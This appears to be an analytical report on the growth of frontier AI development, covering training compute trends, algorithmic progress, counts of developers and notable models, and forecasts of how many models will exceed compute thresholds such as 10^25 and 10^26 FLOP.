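The central estimates imply that Anthropic's computing power grew 5.7-fold in 2025 and DeepMind's 3.8-fold. Both grew much faster than world chip sales, so the leading developers' share of the world's computing power must have been rising. That share cannot rise indefinitely, and as it levels off, Epoch AI expects these developers' growth to depend more directly on total chip production.

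Only part of this capacity goes into building new models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve customers. The share for research and training was higher in 2024, so the computing power used for them grew more slowly than OpenAI's total.

### Training runs

Epoch AI's fastest trend is for individual models. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total among the five largest models at any time. An Epoch AI summary gives a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold a year.

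Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed each one achieves and the length of the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips achieved a third of that on average, the total was about 2 × 10^25 operations. Developers have since used more chips, faster chips and longer runs.

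Part of the increase again comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. Dividing the fivefold annual increase by 3.5 leaves a factor of 1.43 for cheaper computing, close to the 1.49 in the data on chip sales.

Training compute has been growing twice as fast as the computing power sold each year, so the largest run's share of new chips has been doubling annually. This can continue for some years because the share started out tiny. Limits on chips, power and the length of runs will matter more as the share grows.

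A serious weakness of this trend, however, is that the leading developers no longer say how many chips they use for their best models or for how long, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and guesses. Epoch AI's summary, which appears to date from spring 2026, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI released that model in July 2025, so with growth of 5 times a year, another model should have overtaken it within months. Either the largest runs had stopped growing for a while, or someone had trained a larger model without outsiders being able to tell.

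There are precedents for both explanations. Transformer reported Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. OpenAI did not have enough chips to repeat that increase, and it had found cheaper ways to improve its models. Willison (2025) gives an example of what outsiders can miss, quoting a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

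### Kaplan's correction

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a much broader correction in December 2026. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. He also disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier. Many used far fewer operations, according to IT之家.

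If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the estimated growth rate would still be correct. But the error has probably increased, because developers publish less than they used to. If estimates were accurate in 2020 but three times too high in 2026, the true growth rate would be about 4.2 times a year instead of 5. If they were ten times too high in 2026, it would be about 3.4. Even the lower rate would be rapid exponential growth, with a doubling time of just under seven months.

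Kaplan's statement casts doubt on using training compute to rank competitors, since Anthropic was among the leaders in 2026 but trained most of its models with less compute than Grok 4 had used the year before. It does not refute the trend, which follows the largest models regardless of who trains them, because other companies may well have trained models far larger than Anthropic's.

### Better algorithms

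The main reason is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in design, data and training methods that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. Matching a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore take about 10^25 a year later. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 30-fold annual increase in compute with no change in efficiency.

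If algorithms improve sixfold a year, differences in computing power correspond to quite short delays. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.8 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, a difference that better algorithms would make up in about seven months. It had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic, which would take less than three months to make up. These conversions are rough, and they apply only if the company with fewer chips has the better methods. If everyone adopts the same methods at the same time, the company with more chips keeps its lead.

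Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on estimates of training compute, so Kaplan's correction affects both. If a model reached a given level of capability with less compute than outsiders assumed, better methods must have contributed more than they thought. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

Some algorithmic gains favour the companies with the most chips. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one of the biggest was the switch in 2017 and 2018 from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, whose advantage increases with scale. A small developer that adopted the Transformer therefore gained less than a large one.

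Better methods can also improve a model after pretraining. Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. o1 scored higher largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This comparison uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even though a point on the index does not always represent the same gain in capability.

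### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Progress in pretraining has also sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models on a sample of its own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

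The usual scaling laws predict the opposite. They have the form

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of a smaller remainder. Steady exponential growth in compute should therefore reduce the loss more and more slowly. To make it fall seven times as fast through compute alone, OpenAI would have had to fit a normal year's growth into about seven weeks, and keep doing so. No estimate of its chip supply comes near that.

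More efficient training is a likely explanation, but the comparison may exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Any recovery would look fast after that. OpenAI may also have gone back to larger pretraining runs once it had more chips. The test also used only a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact.

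METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data, found a smaller acceleration at the company. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems doing research. Anthropic redacted details of the causes, so outsiders cannot check how much came from extra compute.

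Computing power still matters, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of models it released. Developers now also need chips to run the AI agents that help with research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month. A company short of chips could therefore fall behind in algorithms too, even if its final training runs are small.

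## Counts of developers and models

The growth in computing power described above could come entirely from the same few companies buying more chips, so it doesn't show whether more developers are taking part. The published counts are mixed evidence on that. One count of language-model developers rose fivefold in just over two years, while a widely used count of important new models has fallen since 2023.

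### Developers with a model on the market

The fastest-growing count comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to its June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453 over the same 27 months. On average, the number of developers multiplied by about 2.1 each year, doubling about every eleven months, and the number of models multiplied by about 3.8, doubling about every six months.

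The OECD gets these numbers from price lists. Its software scans the public websites of cloud companies that rent out AI models and records each model's developer and price. The OECD's *AIKoD data* describes this method, which sets no minimum for training compute, so a company with one small model counts as much as Google.

The OECD also defines a model broadly, counting every combination of six traits as a separate model: the base model, variant, version, date of update, number of parameters and context window (how much text the model can handle at once). The same system with two context windows therefore counts as two models. The average developer had 2.4 models in January 2024 and 9.6 in April 2026. On a logarithmic scale, new developers account for 55 per cent of the growth in models, and the rise in models per developer accounts for the rest.

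The OECD can also miss recent arrivals because it has limited access to Chinese websites and new cloud providers appear every month. Small errors in the starting count have a large effect on the estimated growth. If there were 12 developers in January 2024 instead of 9, the yearly growth factor would fall from 2.1 to 1.8.

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), an article about the research behind these counts, described the number of models as "rising exponentially". Two endpoints cannot establish that, because a straight line fits any two points as well as an exponential does. For the number of developers, the straight line adds 17 each year, while the exponential multiplies the total by 2.1 each year. Halfway through the period, in early 2025, there would have been about 28 developers on the straight line and 21 on the exponential. By the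 end of 2031, there would be about 140 on the straight line and 3,000 on the exponential.

### Developers on the economic frontier

A stricter OECD measure counts only developers with a model on the "economic frontier", the set of models that offer the highest quality available at their price. Quality is a weighted average of benchmark scores. Price is a weighted average of the charges for input and output text, with input given three times the weight of output. A model that charges $2 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $8 per million of output therefore has a price of $3.50, before an adjustment for models that also charge for hidden reasoning.

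The number of developers on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, a factor of about 1.6 a year. Steady exponential growth would have produced five developers after two years, and linear growth would have produced six. In June 2025, about ten months before the OECD's latest count, André and colleagues reported that "five to six" developers were taking turns at the frontier, with around ten others close behind. Their count of five to six is consistent with both exponential and linear growth.

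Developers on the economic frontier do not necessarily have the most capable models. A model is on the frontier if nobody sells anything as good for less, so a mediocre model can qualify and an excellent one can be undercut. On average, cheaper and better models replaced 30 per cent of those on the frontier each month. If every model were equally likely to be replaced, the average stay would be just over three months. Some of this turnover comes from companies replacing their own models, though the OECD found that the changes affected both large technology companies and specialist AI developers.

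### Notable models

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) counts "notable" models, meaning new models that were important in some way. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the count grew from 50 in 2020 to 119 in 2023, by an average factor of 1.34 a year, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025.

Later revisions may erase the fall. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), listed only 61 models for 2024, and a year of late additions and other changes raised that total by 61 per cent. The total for 2023 rose from 105 to 119. The figure of 95 for 2025 comes from a snapshot taken in February 2026, and a rise of only 25 per cent would bring it up to the 2023 peak.

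Stanford HAI takes its list from Epoch AI, which sets out its rules in *Inclusion*. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as having more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or the best performance on a recognised benchmark. Staff can also add models at their discretion. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

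A model also qualifies as notable if it cost more to train than $1 million in 2023 prices or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million, and a model that cost $3 million would have to qualify some other way. Because the threshold rises with spending at the frontier, the count of notable models can stay flat even as more developers have budgets that would have been large a few years ago.

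The rules have also changed. An older guide, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, set the citation test at 1,000 instead of 5,000. The count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 between the two Stanford editions, which a stricter citation test could explain.

A few companies produce a growing share of the models on the list. In 2025 OpenAI had 19 notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, or 44 per cent of the total. In the first count for 2024, the top three had about 30 per cent. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 models in 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Stanford HAI assigned 50 models to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and no more than one to any other country. It found that output had fallen in all the major regions.

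### Developers above a compute threshold

Developers can also be counted by the training compute of their models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models from twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Inflection had two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each.

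The count of twelve is uncertain. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had crossed the threshold. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

This list is cumulative, so it can only grow. A fixed threshold also costs less to cross each year, which is one reason Epoch AI expects the number of models above any threshold to keep rising fast.

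### Who has entered, merged or come back

Model releases give a rough record of which developers have joined or rejoined the leading group. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's list of models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, until then little known outside China, releases R1 |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot, another Chinese company, releases Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 11 February 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5 |
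| 8 April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark |
| 22 June 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| By September 2026 | xAI has become SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX |

Some of these apparently new competitors have existed for years. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article, dates the founding of Z.ai to 2019 and the first GLM model to March 2021, two years before GPT-4. The company entered the industry long before it came close to the frontier. Counts of developers near the frontier can therefore grow for years without any new companies, as long as older ones are still catching up.

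Exits from the leading group are just as hard to identify. In March 2026 Meta seemed to be on its way out, because its score on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, had hardly moved for a year. A month later Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, less than three points below the highest score at the time. Mistral had several notable models in 2024 and at most one in 2025, but its Arena score is still competitive.

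The merger of xAI into SpaceX reduced the number of independent companies but not the number of developers, since SpaceXAI still builds the Grok models. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX has also begun renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it now supplies two of its rivals, which xAI did not do in 2025.

Governments mostly take part through companies. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies appear to own most of them. Few of the projects seem to have produced a leading model so far. South Korea's five notable models in 2025 came mostly from LG, a private conglomerate.

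These counts all exclude laboratories that have raised money but have not yet released or documented a model. An increase in newly funded laboratories would therefore appear in the funding figures a year or more before it appeared in these counts.

### How far behind the followers are

A larger number of developers means little if most of them are years behind. Researchers usually measure the distance with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They take the best open-weight model and ask how long ago a closed model first performed as well. The Epoch AI figures below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The others come from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

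| Published | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General (Epoch AI) | 3 |
| May 2026 | General (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| July 2026 | Hacking and other cyber tasks (AISI) | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Working out furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | 7 |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | 6–7 |

These lags show no clear trend. In AISI's tests, the gap in cyber tasks narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the leap that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American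 models.

If the lag stays at around half a year, the followers are improving about as fast as the leaders, and the number of competitors "at or near" the frontier depends mostly on the definition of "near". In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, at least four developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had a model within 5 points of the best score. Widening the margin to 10 points adds Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, for a total of at least seven. The scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

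Among the leaders, the differences have become very small. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's on Arena. By March 2026 the top four developers (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 22 points of one another, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Arena scores resemble the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the chance that the higher-rated side wins is

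P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in points. A lead of 205 points means winning about 76 per cent of decisive votes, and a lead of 22 points means winning 53 per cent.

By the same formula, the best closed model in March 2026 would have beaten the best open-weight model 57 per cent of the time, and the best American model would have beaten the best Chinese one 56 per cent of the time. Stanford HAI gives these gaps as 3.4 and 2.7 per cent of the score, but those percentages have no clear meaning because Arena's scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentages even though the votes were the same. Arena scores may also overstate how good some companies' models are, since developers can tune their models to please Arena's voters.

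### Falling prices

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for text models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving every year. Cheap models from developers behind the leaders probably contributed. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

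Lower prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because even a monopolist may cut prices when its costs fall. The 49 per cent annual improvement in chips' price-performance would alone reduce the cost of a given computation by about a third each year, and more efficient models would reduce costs further. A lower price per token also does not mean that customers spend less, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

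### Who owns the computing power

While more developers have been selling models, ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. An earlier version of the estimate showed the share rising from about 60 per cent to about two thirds, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Both versions measure the stock of chips from incomplete records of who bought them.

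The share of computing power outside the five companies fell from 37 to 29 per cent, but the amount still grew. If the world total grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, the average rate since 2022, it rose about eightfold over those seven quarters, and the amount outside the five companies rose about sixfold. Some of that computing power belongs to specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has dozens of smaller competitors. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling.

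Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Google and Meta together own around a third of the world total but use only part of it for their own frontier models, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without owning a data centre if one of a few large companies, some of them direct rivals, will rent to it.

Revenue is also concentrated. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Chinese companies are a few months behind in capability, but their sales are far smaller, partly because of their low prices and different home market.

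### Which kinds of competitor are multiplying

The yearly factors below put the main counts on one scale.

| What is counted | Change | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with a language model on the market | 9 to 47, January 2024 to April 2026 | 2.1 |
| Developers on the economic frontier | 2 to 8, three years to April 2026 | 1.6 |
| New notable models | 98 to 95, 2024 to 2025 | 0.97 |
| Share of computing power outside the five hyperscalers | 37% to 29%, early 2024 to late 2025 | 0.87 |

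The number of competitors is growing fast if a competitor is any company that sells a language model, or any that offers the best quality at some price. The number of models that advance the field has been flat since 2024, or has declined since its 2023 peak, though late additions could turn either trend into growth. The decline is clearest for competitors that do not depend on a hyperscaler's chips, at least when measured by their share of the world's computing power. Only the OECD's two counts have risen fast enough to be plausibly exponential. Plotting the OECD's monthly totals between the endpoints on a logarithmic scale would show whether the growth is exponential.

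## Statistical extrapolations of how many models will be trained

Two forecasts from spring 2025 project how many models will exceed fixed amounts of training compute, one up to 2028 and the other up to 2030. Both are based on how many models the growth in computing power could produce, rather than simply on the trend in past counts. In both, the number of models grows more slowly than computing power.

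### From computing power to models

Kumar and Manning (April 2025) begin with the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assign 40 per cent of it to training at first and 30 per cent later. They then use Epoch AI's data on notable models to divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years, and set the share that goes to the largest model. Finally, they run a simulation in which they draw individual models at random from the resulting distribution and count those above each threshold.

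In 2023, the last year of the historical data, training took about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total. About 90 per cent of that, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. On Epoch AI's estimates, four models took about three quarters of the total, or 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37 per cent of the total. The others were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2.

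A simplified version of the allocation shows what determines the number of models near the top. Suppose that the models within a factor of ten of the largest are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that their average size is 0.39 times the largest. If they receive 90 per cent of all training compute and the largest model takes a share s, their number is

N = 0.9 / (0.39·s) ≈ 2.3 / s

N is about 6 with the 2023 share of 37 per cent, and about 15 with a share of 15 per cent. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so doubling it makes every model twice as large without adding any near the top. This is why Kumar and Manning's forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest stays at about 14 to 16 a year. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out. That threshold also rises with the frontier, so the definition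 is no better at showing growth in the field as a whole.

### Why the total bends below an exponential

The number of models above a fixed threshold changes differently, because the frontier moves further above it every year. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP are as follows.

| End of year | Models | Increase | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | | |
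| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 1.96 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 1.71 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 1.52 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 1.41 |

Each year adds more models than the last, but the growth factor falls, so the forecast growth is slower than exponential. If the factor stayed at 1.96, the total for 2028 would be about 340, twice the forecast.

The bend follows from the method. The largest model's compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude, so the range of sizes between the threshold and the largest model widens by that much each year. If every tenfold range of sizes holds about 15 new models a year, the number of new models a year above the threshold should rise by 0.61 × 15, or about 9, annually. In the forecast it rises by 10, then 8, then 8. Because this rise is nearly constant, the total number of models grows roughly with the square of time, even though compute grows exponentially.

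If the yearly additions kept rising by 8 each year after 2028, the total would reach 221 in 2029, 285 in 2030 and 357 in 2031, growing by a factor of 1.25 in the final year.

The assumed growth in computing power now looks too high. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) put growth in total capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and sales of new capacity have grown by only 2.5 times a year since 2024. But the forecast does not depend heavily on this assumption. By the rule of thumb above, growth of 3.3 times a year would give about 158 models in 2028, and growth of 2.5 times would give about 147. Neither the number of models nor the growth rate of computing power is therefore a good guide to the other.

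### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared a month later and uses six inputs. Three determine the size of the largest training run: the money invested in its hardware, the price-performance of that hardware, and the length of the run. The other three are the total number of notable models each year, the number with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of compute among models.

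The total includes only models whose training compute is known or can be estimated, which in 2023 meant 44 out of 70. It also counts a model and its later refinements as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which builds on V3, are not counted separately.

The scenarios differ in investment, the number of models and how many of them are near the frontier. The table gives these values for 2030.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
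|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative case assumes that companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their investment. The median case extends past trends. In the aggressive case, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers can afford very large runs. The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. The aggressive case attributes all of that fall to delayed reporting and extends the 25 per cent annual growth from 2010 to 2021.

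The range from 61 to 528 spans scenarios that Epoch AI chose as plausible extremes, so it is not a probability interval. Epoch AI noted that the conservative scenario assumes both low investment and high concentration, which need not go together.

In the median scenario, the total number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, 80 in 2028 and 235 in 2030. The yearly growth factor falls from 3 to 2.7, and then to an average of 1.7 over the last two years. Epoch AI described the growth as slower than exponential. The count grows fast while the threshold is close to the frontier, because the share of new models that pass it rises every year. By 2030 the average training run uses about 10^26 FLOP. Once nearly every notable model passes the threshold, the number of new models above it can grow no faster than the number of notable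 models, which rises by 18 per cent a year in the median scenario.

The two forecasts differ on how many models are near the largest training run. Epoch AI's median forecast of 11 such models in 2030 is based on a historical trend of 11 per cent growth a year. That trend implies 6 or 7 in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's figure. The trend is weak, and the conservative scenario instead uses the median of past years, which is 3.

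### The check against electric power

Epoch AI tested whether the world could supply the electricity its scenarios would need. It added up the training compute of all the projected models, calculated how many state-of-the-art chips would have to run all year to perform it, and multiplied that number by the power each chip needs. The median scenario requires about 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 50 gigawatts in 2030, while the aggressive scenario requires about 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 700 gigawatts in 2030. AI data centres worldwide had about 11 gigawatts in 2024, and Epoch AI expected them to have around 100 in 2030.

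The first versions of the scenarios required even more power. Epoch AI therefore cut the projected investment in the largest run in 2030 from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion in the median case and from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Because power limits already shaped the published forecast, the median scenario's fit within those limits does not independently confirm it.

It passes only if half of the world's AI power goes into training notable models, which is a generous assumption because serving customers and running experiments also take power. The aggressive scenario needs seven times as much power as Epoch AI expected the world's AI data centres to have, and up to $13 trillion of hardware, more than a tenth of the world's yearly output. Epoch AI called this scenario plausible but unlikely.

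The cut also seems to have slowed the median scenario. Epoch AI wrote that the scenario continues the trend in training compute, which was then growing 4.6 times a year. But going from about $3 billion of hardware at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030 takes growth of only about 2.3 times a year. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.3 and runs getting 13 per cent longer each year, the largest run would grow about 3.4 times a year. After 2030, the scenario assumes shortages of power and chips hold growth in investment to 20 per cent a year. The largest run would then grow by a factor of about 1.6 in 2031 if runs stopped getting longer.

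### How sensitive and how accurate the model is

Epoch AI tested how much each input matters by moving it from a low value to a high value while holding the others fixed. The number of models near the frontier has a large effect on the early forecasts for 10^26 FLOP but little effect by 2030, when the frontier is far above that level. The total number of models matters more over time. The spread of compute among models matters throughout, and using the 2017 pattern instead of the 2010 one changes the count by up to a factor of two. Investment matters less than the total number of models or the spread of compute, and chip efficiency and the length of runs hardly matter.

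Epoch AI also tested how well its method would have predicted 2024 from older data. With data up to 2022, its forecasts of the number of new models were off by an average of 5 models across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5. The second result is respectable for a five-year forecast that spans the arrival of large language models, but even an error of 5 is serious at a threshold that only ten models pass. The test was also easier than the real task, because it extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of deriving compute from investment, one of the inputs that differ between the scenarios.

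### What has happened since

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends around the middle of 2025, allows an early check of Kumar and Manning's forecast. About 21 of the models were released in 2024 or earlier, compared with a forecast of 23. The other 12 were released in about half a year, close to the forecast pace of 22 for the whole of 2025. The match is good, but the test is not demanding, because Kumar and Manning published in April 2025 and could see how 2024 had turned out, even though their historical data stopped at 2023.

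The list of 33 models is also imprecise. Only 9 have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates, and 8 have no figure, only an argument that they must have passed the threshold. One model, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. If all 22 other models that Epoch AI could not rule out had also passed, the total would be 55.

Later counts face the same problem on a larger scale. The forecasts to test are 45 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 and 77 at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's medians of about 10 and 30 models above 10^26 FLOP on the same dates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* plots Epoch AI's data as of late November 2026, but it leaves out models without a compute figure, so counting the points above a line would give too low a total. Even estimates labelled "likely" can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so a model estimated at 3 × 10^25 FLOP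 could be below the European threshold or above the Californian one.

The best indication for the lower threshold is an expectation rather than a count. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning forecast that 32 will pass it during 2026, which is consistent with Bertuzzi's report if "coming months" covers most of a year.

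The number of models above the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, may have fallen short of the projection. Epoch AI lists estimates above this threshold for only two models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and labels the second estimate speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Some models without an estimate, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also have exceeded the threshold, but reaching 10 by the end of the year would have required several more.

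The very largest runs are further behind. If the record had grown 4.6 times a year since Grok 3 in February 2025, it would now be about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times the largest run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary. In the median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear a year after the first above 10^26, which would be early 2026. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. He estimated it would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

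Undisclosed runs could close part of the gap, but Kaplan's statement about Claude is a reason not to assume that every leading model is very large. It also shows that counts near the frontier are sensitive to errors in compute estimates. If the estimates for all five Claude models on the list were three times too high, the count above 10^25 FLOP would fall from 33 to 32, and the count above 10^26 would fall from two to one. For 10^26, the public evidence fits the conservative scenario of about 10 models at the start of 2027 at least as well as it fits the median.

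Growth has held up better at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which has a longer record. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed 2 models above it in 2017, 5 in 2020, 32 in 2022 and 127 in October 2024. The average yearly growth factor was about 1.4 in the first interval, 2.5 in the second and 2.0 or slightly more in the third. Another 94 models probably belonged on the list in 2024, which would make 221, and by May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324. The total was thus still close to doubling every year about eight years after the first models passed the threshold, whereas Kumar and Manning's growth factor for 10^25 FLOP drops to 1.41 within six years of GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because their forecasts cover notable models, which made up fewer than half of the 324, and because Epoch AI may have become better at finding models. But if small developers keep training models in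 such numbers, a count of all models above 10^25 FLOP could easily exceed the forecasts for notable ones.

### More models without more developers

None of these forecasts covers how many companies will train the models. Twelve developers produced the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, a total of 165 models in 2028 would mean 60 developers. But the original twelve could also supply the 48 new models forecast for 2028 by training four each, and OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025.

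The number of models near the frontier is a closer measure of the number of leading competitors, but still a rough one. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, one or two developers keep up the spending, and there are three models a year near the largest training run. At the same ratio, the 11 models in the median scenario would come from four to seven developers, about as many as there are now.

The number of models depends partly on whether modified models are counted. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, while Epoch AI's forecast would leave such a model out. Epoch AI named the number of developers as a priority for future forecasts.

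### Whether curve fitting can find a ceiling

A falling growth factor can look like the start of an S-curve. Kumar and Manning's forecast shows why that is a risky inference. Three equally spaced values a, b and c are enough to fix the ceiling L of a logistic curve:

L = b·(ab + bc − 2ac) / (b² − ac)

A logistic curve fitted to the forecasts for 2024 to 2026 (23, 45 and 77) has a ceiling of about 170 models. The ceiling rises to about 225 if the curve is fitted to the forecasts for 2025 to 2027, and to about 345 with those for 2026 to 2028. It keeps rising because the forecast itself has no ceiling, and its yearly additions are still increasing in 2028. By then the forecast total has almost reached 170 and is still growing by 41 per cent a year.

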